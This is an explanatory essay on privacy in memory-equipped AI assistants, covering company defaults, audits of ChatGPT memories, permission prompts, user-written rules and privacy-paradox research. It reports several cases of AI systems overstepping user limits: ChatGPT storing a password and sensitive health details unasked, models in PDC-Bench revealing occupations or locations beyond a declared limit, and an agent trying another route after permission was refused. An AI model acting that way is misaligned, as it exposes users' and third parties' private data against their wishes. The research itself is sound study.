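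There is also a good reason to loosen the rule. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), an OpenAI employee, Wadsworth Kaplan, described asking ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT recommended a fifth because of lab results she had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. An assistant that had ignored those results because they concerned her health would have served her worse. This is one anecdote from someone whose employer sells the product, but withholding too much in this way is surely common. An assistant with a long memory is also harder to leave, so the company gains from the looser rule whether or not the user does.

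Other companies have written quite different rules:

- Google's concerns what the model concludes. Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions about sensitive data like your health", according to Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, but will discuss such data if the user brings it up.
- Meta has said that Muse learns about people from public information and "from what you've chosen to share", as Grantham-Philips reported, which excludes no kind of fact. Its clearest list concerns advertising. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its assistant to choose adverts, except conversations on topics such as health, religion, politics and sexual orientation.
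- Anthropic made memory optional when it brought the feature to Claude for workplaces in September 2025, and gave each project a separate memory, so that one client's affairs would not turn up in work for another.
- Microsoft switched memory on by default in its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, in 2025, and let both employers and employees turn it off.

Of these, Anthropic's separate memories come closest to contextual integrity, because they keep information in the setting where the user shared it and don't depend on a list of sensitive categories. They work less well for a personal agent, because its user mostly doesn't divide their life into projects.

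### What users can see

OpenAI also changed the memory system itself. Originally, ChatGPT wrote short notes during a conversation and kept them in a list that the user could read and prune. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that combines many conversations into a picture of the user that changes over time. At first this only supplemented the notes. OpenAI began rolling out a more capable version on 4 June 2026, the date Thurrott gives. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a memory that a user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a memory that they went. OpenAI reports that the new system is better at recalling facts, following preferences and staying up to date, but its published account of those tests includes no measure of whether the system leaves sensitive facts out.

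Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, correct it, and say which topics it should bring up. But the summary may omit details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary", according to OpenAI's help page. The list of sources beneath an answer may also be incomplete. The woman with arthritis can choose "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT less likely to refer to her diagnosis but deletes nothing. To remove the diagnosis, she has to delete any saved memory of it, the chat where she mentioned it and any file that contains it, and disconnect any app that holds it.

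OpenAI is more cautious with institutions. In its healthcare product and in regulated company workspaces, the new memory system is off until an administrator makes it available. So a hospital gets a protective default for the same kind of information that may appear in a patient's memory summary at home.

### The rule in practice

One good argument for defaults is that they are public. If a company states a rule, outsiders can check whether its product follows it. They can't do that with a judgment that a model makes silently and differently for each user. Dash and colleagues ran this kind of check on ChatGPT's memory.

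Eighty regular ChatGPT users, recruited on the research platform Prolific, used their GDPR right to a copy of their data to request their histories from OpenAI, then donated them to the researchers. The researchers searched the histories for the entries ChatGPT makes when it updates its memory and found 2,050 memories belonging to 65 of the 80 people. They then traced each memory to the message that triggered it.

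The researchers searched those messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory" to find out who had started each update. Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained one, so the other 96% of memories had no detected request.

The researchers gave each memory to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, together with the GDPR's definitions. GPT-4o labelled 7% of the memories as containing special-category data, most often about health, and 54% of participants had at least one such memory. That 54% must refer to the 65 people who had any memories, which makes it about 35 people. The paper also reports that 91% of participants had memories containing ordinary personal data, and 91% of all 80 participants would be about 73 people, more than the 65 with memories. So many people can have a special-category memory, even though only 7% of memories are labelled that way, because each person had 32 memories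 on average.

OpenAI openly allows ChatGPT to save useful details unasked, so the 96% figure alone does not show that it broke a rule. The important question is whether users asked it to save the sensitive ones. About 144 of the 2,050 memories (7%) were sensitive. Even if all 84 detected requests had been for sensitive memories, which is very unlikely, about 60 sensitive memories would remain without a detected request.

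Both counts are rough. A keyword search misses requests like "keep in mind that I'm diabetic". The search terms the paper lists are all English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some of their requests too. It can also wrongly count questions like "do you remember that film?" as requests.

The labels are a bigger worry. Two of the researchers labelled 100 English memories by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time on average. Much of that 26% disagreement may have come from the vaguer category of personal data, but we can't tell from the average. The true share of special-category memories could therefore be well above or below the reported 7%.

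The GDPR's list is only a proxy for OpenAI's rule, which gave a few examples of "sensitive" but no definition. People willing to donate their chat histories to strangers are probably more open than most.

In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Kiran Garimella examined a larger and more international set of donated histories, with 12,112 memories from 766 people, including users in India, Brazil and Pakistan. GPT-5 labelled the memories and found signs of an explicit request behind only 0.6%, even fewer than in the smaller study. About 65% of memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style.

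Garimella classed 84 memories, or 0.7%, as highly sensitive. This figure measures something different from the rate that Dash and colleagues found, which is about ten times higher. Garimella's category covers passwords, account details, medical records, and matters such as addiction or domestic violence. It leaves out much of what the GDPR protects, such as a passing mention of someone's religion.

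The individual entries are more informative than the rate. One memory contained a student's database username and password. Others listed psychiatric drugs with exact doses or recorded a fertility treatment. When memory launched, OpenAI's Joanne Jang told Fortune (2024) that the feature was designed to refuse to save passwords. Garimella describes the analysis as a first pass that took a few hours and still needs manual checking, so the percentages may be inaccurate. But a person can recognize a password stored in plain text without relying on a labelling model's judgment, and a public rule against saving passwords lets an outsider identify it as a failure.

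Both studies concern the older system of saved notes, which an auditor could count. A constantly changing picture of the user is harder to audit this way, and an auditor who relied on the new summary would see only what OpenAI had judged suitable to include. Outsiders can therefore audit defaults only as far as the company or the law gives them something to examine.

### One rule for unlike people

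Even a rule that ChatGPT followed perfectly would suit some users badly. The woman with arthritis may be tired of explaining her condition every time she asks for a recipe or help choosing a keyboard. Another woman with the same diagnosis may share her account with a colleague and not want ChatGPT to mention it. No single default for health information suits both, and users disagree a good deal about which permissions they would give an agent.

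Users can change the setting, but the default still matters if few of them do. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of users want their health details kept out of memory and 30% want them in, and that one in ten of those whom the default doesn't suit changes it. A protective default then leaves 27% of users with the wrong setting, and a permissive one leaves 63%. The protective default more than halves the number of mistakes, which is a strong reason to study what most people want before setting a default. But the company still can't tell which users make up the 27%. The calculation also gives every mistake equal weight, although an unwanted disclosure may harm one person far more than a forgotten diagnosis harms another.

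A company could do better by setting different defaults for different groups. OpenAI, for example, treats hospitals separately and offers parental controls for teenagers' memory. But these groups are still coarse, and to sort people more finely, the company would have to learn what some of them want to keep from it.

The other objection is that the company has a stake in the default it chooses. Garimella points out that a memory file has many of the ingredients of an advertising profile, including what a person is worried about or trying to buy. Article 25 of the GDPR offers some check, since it requires companies to process, by default, only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. But the company describes the purpose, and if the purpose is "personalization", almost any fact about a person might be necessary. Publicity also helps, because journalists and rivals can compare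 companies' rules. This works best when the rules are specific, and OpenAI's main page on memory has become less specific.

Defaults also affect people other than the user. Garimella found identifying details about such people in 703 memories, from more than a quarter of the users. The details included children's names and ages, a spouse's employer, and the behaviour of former partners. These people can't switch off a memory in somebody else's account, and most will never know it exists.

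## Sensitivity declared by the user

If the default doesn't suit a user, she can tell the agent what she wants instead. The woman with rheumatoid arthritis might want her agent to use the diagnosis when it suggests recipes or exercises, but never to mention it to her employer. There is a good reason to let her declare this, because she knows things about her life that no company or model has access to. But she has to put it in a form the agent can use, and each form leaves out part of what she means.

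In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, and tried five commercial agents. Some proposals offer fixed choices such as "Always", "Once" and "Never". Others let the user fill in structured rules or write ordinary sentences, and one accepts computer code.

### Permission prompts

A permission prompt asks the user about one action just before the agent takes it. It can capture context better than any rule written beforehand, because the fact to be shared and its recipient are known by then. But many prompts omit these details. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives examples that ask only whether to allow "this action".

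Prompts also depend on the user's attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But in an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

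Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing prompts with an automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and people may read a prompt about their own medical records more carefully. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers got worse as the session went on.

Approval is therefore weak evidence of what someone wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, likewise concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the task. Refusal is probably better evidence, since few people refuse out of habit.

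Many users stop the prompts by choosing "always allow", as Robb did. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* calls this the most common way for products to reduce prompts, and notes that each click permanently expands the agent's permissions.

### Standing rules

A user can instead write rules before the agent starts work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people without a professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: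 spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

The 35 rule writers set 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask". For private information, 23 of them chose "ask", 10 chose "never" and 2 chose "allow". An "ask" rule postpones the decision until a later prompt. The rule writers then approved many of the actions they were supposed to catch, blocking about 40% of the seven unwanted actions, compared with about 60% in the group that decided on every action.

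When the agent wanted to read private messages, 17 of the 23 rule writers who saw the prompt agreed, compared with 12 of the 34 people who decided on everything. This comparison is a little unfair, because the ten strictest rule writers had chosen "never" and saw no prompt. But if we count everyone, including the two rule writers who had chosen "allow", the agent read the messages of 54% of the rule writers and 35% of the other group. Yan could not establish why. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel protected, since they reported as much control as the other groups.

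The categories were also very broad. Before setting rules, participants judged two example actions in each category. Of the 114 "ask" rules, 53 came from people who gave different answers for the two examples, and 51 from people who wanted the agent to ask in both cases. So nearly half of these rules may reflect a category that was too broad, and a similar share seem to reflect a real wish to decide each time.

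Rules about types of data have the same problem. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarizes a study in which 203 American adults set permissions for an imagined AI assistant. The same person would often let one app have a type of data, such as location, but refuse it to another. A rule to always or never share location wouldn't match those choices.

### A written privacy statement

A written statement lets people say things that no menu offers. For *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) collected statements from 307 smartphone users in the United States and Britain, who imagined they were setting up an automatic permission assistant. Participants were guided by four questions about how comfortable they were sharing personal information, how they weighed privacy against convenience, which information they found sensitive, and whom they trusted.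 One wrote, "I grant all permissions an app wants/needs." The median participant spent about eight minutes on the task.

The participants then decided whether particular apps should have access to their calendar, camera, contacts, location, microphone or photos. Most tasks named only the app and the permission, but some described a situation, such as pressing a button to phone a driver. The participants made 14,682 decisions, not counting answers such as "not sure". The researchers had language models make the same decisions, first without each participant's statement and then with it.

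GPT-4o matched 66.5% of the participants' decisions without the user's written statement and 70.4% with it. Mistral Medium 3 went from 67.4% to 69.9%. Refusing every request would have matched 56%, the share that participants refused. GPT-4o therefore gained about ten points over that baseline from its general knowledge of apps and people, and only four more from the statement.

Individual results varied widely around the averages, with agreement rising by 55 points for one participant and falling by 33 for another. The researchers examined the ten people whom the statement helped most and the ten whom it hurt most. Those it helped had made strong statements and acted on them, granting or refusing nearly everything. Some of those it hurt had also made strong statements but then decided the opposite way. This resembles the privacy paradox, the reported gap between what people say about privacy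 and what they do. Others had written balanced statements, which give a model little to apply, and had made mixed decisions.

The model agreed only slightly more with people who wrote longer statements. The correlation between length and agreement was 0.18, so length accounts for about 3% of the variation between people. Asking about phones rather than privacy in general made no clear difference, and neither did having a chatbot ask the questions.

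Participants also often disagreed with one another. Of the tasks that described a situation, the researchers classed 15 as matters of personal preference. More than 75% of participants gave the same answer on only 4 of these. They reached that level of agreement on only 38 of the 84 tasks that named just an app and a permission.

When a participant and a model disagree, the participant may be the one who made the mistake. Groschupp and colleagues showed participants some of GPT-4o's personalized decisions, along with its reasons, and asked whether they agreed. In 611 of these cases, the participant and GPT-4o had initially disagreed about whether to allow or deny access.

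| Participant's first decision | GPT-4o's decision | Cases | Participant then sided with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Deny | 326 | 60% |
| Allow once | Deny | 65 | 65% |
| Deny | Allow | 220 | 27% |
| All disagreements | | 611 | 49% |

GPT-4o may have corrected something the participants had overlooked, or it may just have persuaded them. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which, because everyone read the model's reasons before answering. A better test would also have the model argue for the opposite decision and measure how many people it persuaded. The difference between 60% and 27% is some evidence against pure persuasion, since people who accept any fluent argument should accept one for sharing as readily as one for caution. But choosing caution has no downside in a survey, while on a real phone it stops a feature from working.

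The statements mostly made the model more cautious. GPT-4o allowed something the participant had refused in 16.4% of decisions without the statement and 10.4% with it. It refused something the participant had allowed in 17.2% of decisions without the statement and 19.2% with it.

An agent could also leave decisions to the user when the model is unsure. Under one such setting, GPT-4o decided 64% of the requests and never allowed anything the participant had refused. But in 30% of its decisions, it refused something the participant had allowed. The researchers found this setting using the same data they tested it on, so with other users it might allow some things they would refuse.

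Part of the problem may be that people are bad at describing their own preferences. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The agent correctly predicted 71% of their later choices from the instructions, and 74% when it saw their 13 earlier choices instead. Just two of those earlier choices were as useful as the instructions. Instructions written by an AI worked about as well as the choices, so the preferences could be put into words, but most participants hadn't done it well. Privacy preferences are probably harder to describe than risk preferences, because they also depend on who is asking and why.

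### Judging sample disclosures

People may find it easier to recognize an acceptable message than to describe one, so Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, showed people sample messages and asked which ones they would accept. In one scenario, someone tells a mutual friend about the new daily routine of Emily, who has survived violence by a partner. The least revealing message mentions only that a friend is settling into a healthier routine. The most revealing gives Emily's name, says that she jogs in the park each morning, and names the organization whose meeting she attended. The researchers wrote nine versions by combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability, meaning how easily a reader could tell whom the message is about.

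The 169 participants, all in the United States, each judged the nine versions in about ten scenarios. Some answered as the sender, others as the recipient or the person the message was about. This gave 1,650 sets of nine answers, and the researchers treat each set as one privacy boundary. Participants accepted some versions and rejected others in 72% of the sets, accepted all nine in 15%, and accepted none in 13%.

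A yes-or-no rule fits only the 28% who accepted all or nothing. If Emily's friend tells an agent not to mention her recovery, the agent will also withhold the harmless version, but if the friend allows it, the agent may reveal where to find her every morning. A single scale from "less" to "more" would not be enough either, because detail and identifiability can matter separately. For example, someone might accept a full account of a friend's therapy if nobody could tell whose it was.

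The scenarios came from a collection of information flows that break general privacy norms. An agent that blocked whatever broke a norm would have blocked them all, but participants rejected every version only 13% of the time. Boundaries may be simpler for everyday messages, where more people would presumably accept everything.

Two participants who judged the same scenario from the same position gave the same answer on 59% of the versions, on average, compared with 50% for coin tosses. One person's answers across different scenarios matched on 64%. So what a woman accepts about Emily's recovery is a weak guide to what she would accept about a colleague's debts. Sample messages capture a boundary in fine detail, but only for the situation the user has judged, and no user will judge nine versions of every situation.

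Guo and colleagues also asked some participants to imagine that a person sent the message, and others that the sender's AI assistant sent it automatically. Participants were no stricter overall and no more sensitive to detail when an assistant sent the message, but they were less tolerant of being identified or of others being identified. People sharing their own information were 24 points less likely to accept a general message that named them if an assistant sent it. When an assistant was the sender, recipients were also less willing to accept messages that named someone, but more willing to accept detailed messages about a third person they could not identify.

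The boundary a user sets for her own messages may therefore be wrong for messages her agent writes. Since participants only imagined the messages, it is unclear whether this effect would last once people were used to agents writing for them.

### Controls on each message and separate personas

A control on each message could also let a user choose, as she types, which facts her agent may remember and which it should forget, without having to formulate a rule. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) raised this idea in interviews with 12 disabled adults who used or had used assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Eight of them discussed it and four declined it.

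The four gave different reasons. One said they would not notice whether the assistant had saved something, another was happy with memory as it was, and a third did not want an assistant to remember them at all. The fourth (P2), who has muscular dystrophy, objected that nobody can specify in advance when a fact will be relevant: "Can you define when those occur? I can't define that." Twelve interviews can't show how common this objection is, but it is a good argument even if few people make it.

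Most of the participants wanted assistants to remember some things, and seven of the 12 welcomed not having to explain their disability again. Problems arose when an assistant used a fact where it didn't apply. P2 once told an assistant that caregivers prepare things in the morning. Now, whenever it suggests a glass of water before bed, it adds that a caregiver should loosen the bottle cap, even if no caregiver is there.

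P2 deals with this by using one assistant for business and another for personal life, with separate personas for nutrition and mental health. A persona is a version of an assistant with its own instructions and, ideally, its own memory. This separation keeps a fact in its original setting, as Claude's separate project memories do. But a persona then misses relevant facts from other settings, and the approach works only if the personas stay apart. When P2 asked Gemini, outside the nutrition persona, where to have dinner with a friend, it replied that the plan didn't fit P2's diet. Even so, P2 would rather correct an assistant that knows too little than one that has mixed up facts from different settings.

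Some participants told assistants what they needed without disclosing their diagnosis. P10, who is blind, tells assistants only how to present information, for example, that it must work with a screen reader. This works well for formatting, but it would be less useful to someone who wants advice about medication.

### Declaring relevance in advance

P2's objection to a control on each message can be set out as an argument:

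1. The control makes the user decide now whether the assistant may remember a fact.
2. Whether the assistant should use the fact depends on a later context, such as what the user is doing and who will see the answer.
3. The user can't foresee all these contexts.
4. So no decision that she makes now will be right for all of them.

Taheri and colleagues accept this, writing that "the norm lives in the future context". The argument seems right as an objection to a control that only lets the user choose between remembering and forgetting. The woman with arthritis wants her agent to consider the diagnosis when it suggests a recipe but not when it drafts a cover letter, and with such a control she has to make the same choice for both.

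But a decision made now can differ by context. She could tell the agent to use her diagnosis for cooking and exercise but not for anything to do with work. She can do this without foreseeing every recipe, just as someone can say "don't tell my mother" without foreseeing every phone call. P2 said they couldn't define when a fact would be relevant, but immediately added a rule of this kind, that the business assistant never needs to know about their diet.

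P2's two remarks are consistent if it is easier to say where a fact doesn't belong than to list everywhere it does. But even a rule that says where a fact doesn't belong has exceptions. If the business assistant has to order lunch for P2 and a client, it needs to know about the diet. If the woman with arthritis wants an ergonomic keyboard from her employer, the agent may have to mention her diagnosis at work, which her rule forbids. She could write an exception, but she would have to think of the case first.

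When a user sets a rule for a context such as work, the model still determines which situations count as work. Gemini treated P2's dinner with a friend as a conversation about food, which was a plausible reading. Declared sensitivity therefore depends partly on inferred sensitivity.

Yan's participants may have felt this difficulty. Most of them chose "ask" for private information, although "never" would have blocked only unwanted actions that day, which they couldn't have known when they set their rules. Asking later answers P2's objection because the context is known by then, but it also brings back the prompts that people approve without much thought.

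A compromise is to build rules from the user's past decisions. Yan suggests that if a user keeps approving messages to one recipient, the agent could propose a rule for that recipient and ask her to confirm it. She would not have to come up with the rule herself. But if she approved the messages because she was tired of being asked, she may confirm the rule for the same reason.

Another participant in the disability interviews, P4, wanted the assistant to explain why it was bringing up something from an earlier conversation. The user could then correct its reading of the context straight away. This would work well in a private chat, but the correction would come too late if the agent had already written to the user's employer.

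### Whether models keep a declared limit

Even a clear declaration is useful only if the agent follows it. Several people in the disability interviews had seen assistants fail to do this. P2's assistant had information about P2's muscular dystrophy but still suggested getting up for a walk.

In *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)*, Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma (2026) tested how well models obey limits on how much detail they disclose. Each of the 16,105 tests contains an invented person's profile and a task, and most also set a limit on one attribute: location, age, ethnicity or occupation. For example, the profile says that someone comes from San Francisco, and the limit allows the model to mention only the country. The model can then say "United States", but "California" breaks the limit even though it doesn't reveal the city.

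To score the answers, the researchers arranged the possible values in levels, such as continent, country, state and city. A second model judged the most specific level a reader could work out from each answer. If that level was more specific than the limit allowed, the answer counted as a violation.

On average, the eleven models broke the limit in 10.0% of the cases where they could have, as judged by GPT-4o, and in 13.7% as judged by Claude Sonnet 5. By GPT-4o's count, 62% of the violations were answers like "California", which were too specific but didn't give the exact fact. Searching the answers for the private value would have missed more than 80% of the violations. One model, told to reveal nothing about a teacher's occupation, wrote that the person designs "individualized education programs".

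The task and the limit on what models could reveal mattered more than the choice of model. For people whose profiles gave an exact job, models broke the limit 16% of the time if they could reveal a fairly narrow group of jobs, 25% if they could reveal only a broader field, and 36% if they could reveal only the sector. They broke a complete ban 31% of the time. So a user who asks for more privacy about her job may be less likely to get what she asked for.

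The task had an even larger effect. Models broke a complete ban on revealing the person's occupation in 0.2% of cases when recommending productivity habits, but in 68.7% when describing the person's professional background.

The second task is a fair test, even though it is hard to describe a career without revealing anything about the job, because a good human assistant would point out the contradiction. The models did so in only 1.6% of such cases. Real users will also create these conflicts by accident. Someone who tells her agent in March never to reveal her occupation may forget the rule and ask it for a short biography in October.

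The 10% figure depends on which tasks and limits the researchers chose, so it does not estimate how often real agents break their users' limits. The judges also disagreed with human annotators on roughly one answer in six. Fujita and colleagues did not test stronger models that were already available, such as Claude Opus 5, which may do better. But newer models were not always an improvement. GPT-5 broke fewer limits than GPT-4o, while the two judges disagreed about whether Claude Sonnet 5 was better or worse than Sonnet 4.6.

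Software outside the model can enforce some limits more reliably. Twelve of the 21 systems Michael and Roesner reviewed leave the final check to ordinary code or the user, so the agent can't override it. Such code can stop an agent from writing to a particular address, but it can't detect that a description of someone's duties reveals their job. It also works only if the actions each rule covers are correctly identified. When Yan had a language model sort an agent's tools into categories, a simulated "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

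Blocking one approach may not be enough either. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, and the agent then tried another approach, so the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. The woman with arthritis might therefore do better to define her most important limits by recipient. "Never write to my employer without asking me" is much easier to enforce than "never reveal my illness", though the agent will also have to ask her before it sends her employer a message just to confirm a meeting.

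## What people say about privacy and what they do

Even if a user has never said what she considers private, her agent can look for evidence in how she behaves. Suppose the woman with rheumatoid arthritis has discussed her hands with a chatbot, bought her medicine on a pharmacy loyalty card and posted in a patients' forum under her own name. Her agent is now booking a trip she is taking with colleagues, and one of them asks why she needs a ground-floor room. The agent could conclude from her past behaviour that she doesn't mind who knows, and mention the diagnosis.

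The same woman might say in a survey that her health is nobody else's business. Researchers call this kind of mismatch the privacy paradox, and some commentators conclude from it that people don't value privacy much. If they are right, an agent can ignore what she says and follow her habits.

### Two claims under one name

The term "privacy paradox" covers two claims. The first is that people say they value privacy highly yet give up personal data for very little. The second is that people who worry more about privacy share just as much as those who worry less.

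Either claim can be true without the other. If most people in a town post ten photos a week and those who worry about privacy post nine, the worriers still share a great deal, but less than their neighbours.

Only the claim about how much people share could support the agent's reasoning. If worried and unworried people really behaved alike, nobody could tell from the woman's behaviour whether she was worried. People usually cite the paradox as a reason to dismiss what others say about privacy, but if worry made no difference to sharing, that would be an equally good reason not to infer how worried people are from what they share.

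### Pizza and gift cards

Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne were among the first to test the privacy paradox explicitly, according to *A longitudinal analysis of the privacy paradox* by Dienlin, Masur and Trepte. In 2007, Norberg and her colleagues compared the personal details people said they would give a company with what the same people gave when someone later asked. The participants disclosed more than they had said they would. So people are bad at predicting what they will disclose, but the experiment can't show whether they would stand by what they intended or what they did. Refusing a person is also harder than ticking "no" on a questionnaire.

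*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), which first circulated in 2017, reports the best-known example. During the launch of a digital wallet to thousands of MIT students, the researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some of the students free pizza in return. The offer sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy.

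The students also had to pick a wallet, and the researchers varied the order of the options. This order affected which wallet students chose, often against their stated privacy preferences.

The addresses that students traded for pizza belonged to their friends, so the trade doesn't show how much the students valued their own privacy. It is better evidence that people are careless with each other's data, which matters when someone connects an inbox full of other people's messages to an agent. The students' choice of wallet did concern their own privacy, but if the order of a list can change that choice, it is weak evidence of what they wanted.

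In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) measured how much people's privacy choices depend on how the options are presented. Over three weekend days, their assistants asked women entering two clothing stores in a mall near Pittsburgh to fill in a short survey about spending money. The survey was a decoy for the real experiment, which was the choice of a Visa gift card as the reward. One card held $10 and was anonymous, while the other held $12 but linked the woman's name to her purchases with it.

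Some women received the anonymous card and could swap it for the $12 one. Others received the $12 card and could swap it for the anonymous one. Two more groups started with neither card and picked one from a sheet that described both.

| How the choice began | Women | Ended with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|---|
| Received the anonymous card and could swap it | 71 | 52.1% |
| Picked a card, with the anonymous one described first | 83 | 42.2% |
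| Picked a card, with the anonymous one described second | 60 | 26.7% |
| Received the $12 card and could swap it | 62 | 9.7% |

Swapping took no effort, because both bins of cards were within arm's reach. The women also seem to have understood the terms, since 95.7% of a fifth group chose the anonymous card when it was the one worth $12.

All the women in the table could choose between the same two cards, so a woman who would always give up $2 for anonymity, or never would, should have ended up with the same card in any of the four groups. Many evidently had no such fixed preference. The researchers assigned the starting cards at random, so about 32 of the 62 women who received the $12 tracked card would presumably have kept the anonymous card if they had started with it. Only six swapped to get it. Of the 56 who kept the tracked card, then, roughly 26 would have turned down the extra $2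 to stay anonymous if they had started with the other card. By that measure, an agent that took keeping the tracked card as proof that a woman didn't mind being tracked would have been wrong about nearly half of the 56.

Acquisti and colleagues estimate that privacy was worth about 5.5 times as much to women who already had it as to women who would have had to buy it, compared with an average ratio of about 2.9 for ordinary goods. The estimate is rough because they assumed each woman valued her privacy at either nothing or exactly $2. The sample was also small and came from one mall, though the researchers say their surveys of other groups gave consistent results. Economists often infer what people value from what they choose, which they call revealed preference. The researchers argue that such inferences "lose their normative standing" if choices about privacy are this malleable.

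### How well worry predicts sharing

*Online privacy concerns and privacy management* (Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar, 2017) combined 166 studies from 34 countries, with 75,269 participants. People who worried more about privacy shared less information, used fewer online services and took more measures to protect themselves. But worry did not predict whether they used social networks.

The link between worry and sharing is weak. Across the 37 studies that measured it, the correlation was −0.13, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that more worry always goes with less sharing. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Yu and colleagues found an even weaker correlation of −0.06 and concluded that the privacy paradox exists.

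Dienlin and Sun (2021) reran that analysis in *Does the privacy paradox exist?* and found serious errors. Yu and colleagues had compared a statistical model in which worry directly affects sharing with one in which it doesn't. They preferred the model without the direct effect because it seemed to fit the data far better, with an error score of 0.008 compared with 0.368. But the correct score for that model was 0.08, and the other model can't have scored 0.368 because it has enough free parameters to fit the data perfectly.

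Even with correct scores, Yu and colleagues' test of the paradox would have missed part of the effect of worry on sharing. Worry can reduce sharing indirectly by changing what people intend to share, and they left this out. They also treated the failure to find an effect as proof that there was none. Their data included a stronger correlation of −0.165 between sharing and how risky people thought it was.

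Many individual studies probably found no link because they were too small. Dienlin and colleagues calculate that a study needs 762 people to detect a correlation of −0.13 in 95% of cases, but the median study had 300. A study with 300 people would miss it nearly four times in ten.

For their own, much larger study, they interviewed a representative sample of 1,403 people in Germany three times, six months apart. People who worried more about privacy than others shared slightly less. People also shared slightly less than usual when they were more worried than usual, so the link doesn't come only from lasting differences between people, such as their upbringing. But a change in worry had no detectable effect on sharing six months later.

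So people who worry more about privacy do share slightly less on average. But the correlation is too weak to help an agent much in predicting either one from the other. If worry and sharing both roughly follow a bell curve, guessing that someone who shares more than average worries less than average will be right about 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

### From "she shared it" to "she doesn't mind"

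When the agent concludes that the woman won't mind a colleague hearing about her arthritis, it relies on four assumptions about her earlier disclosures:

1. She noticed that she was making a choice about privacy.
2. She understood who would get the information and what they might do with it.
3. She had an acceptable alternative.
4. She would make the same choice in the new setting.

People often don't notice that they are making a choice about privacy. Acquisti and colleagues describe an experiment by Tsai and others in which online shoppers paid moderately more to buy from shops with better privacy protection, but only when the researchers made information about it prominent. Later experiments by other teams found both results again. In one of them, shoppers chose between two shops, one of which asked for more sensitive data. They tended to buy from the cheaper shop, and showed no preference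 when prices were equal. They may not have cared, or they may not have been paying attention to the forms.

Some people deliberately avoid learning how their choices affect their privacy. *Privacy and Information Avoidance* (Svirsky, 2022) describes an experiment in which some participants could see that they were choosing between a bonus of about 50 cents and more privacy. Others saw the two payments but had to click to find out which privacy setting came with each. People who were willing to pay nearly an hour's wages for privacy also gave their data away for small bonuses if they could avoid seeing the consequences. They didn't avoid information this way when both options involved only money, so the effort of clicking alone doesn't explain their behavior.

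In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Svirsky (2018) had run one round of the experiment a few weeks earlier, and repeated it at the height of the scandal and again a month later. People's privacy preferences hadn't changed, but they avoided the information less. So when a user clicks past a privacy notice, the agent shouldn't assume that she would still agree after reading it.

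*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 67% of American adults said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their data. Cofone argues that people who disclose data for small rewards are mostly responding sensibly to risks they can't estimate, whereas the usual alternative explanation is that they give in to temptation.

The two explanations predict different behaviour. People who expect to be tempted should pay to commit themselves in advance, while people who are uncertain should pay to wait for more information. Cofone tested this with 357 Americans, who could choose a $5 Starbucks voucher, or a $7 one if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink. They could decide immediately, or wait a week for an email with more details about the website. Waiting cost one group $1, and deciding immediately cost another group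 $1.

| Group | Private voucher now | Public voucher now | Decided later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra cost | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting cost $1 | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Deciding now cost $1 | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Cofone concludes that uncertainty matters more than temptation, because 14% paid to wait while only 10% paid to commit to privacy. But that is 17 people against 12, so the difference could easily be chance. The jump to 61% is more convincing, but anyone who wanted an extra dollar also had a reason to wait. In that group, 29% gave up a dollar to take the public voucher immediately, which neither protected their privacy nor got them more information, presumably because they just wanted to be finished. The experiment is therefore only modest evidence that uncertainty matters more than temptation.

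Ignorance can't be the whole explanation either. Athey and colleagues found that students who got more information about the privacy trade-offs went against their stated preferences just as much. But students gave up privacy more readily after reading reassuring but irrelevant information. These findings give reason to doubt that a well-written consent screen makes a user's click meaningful.

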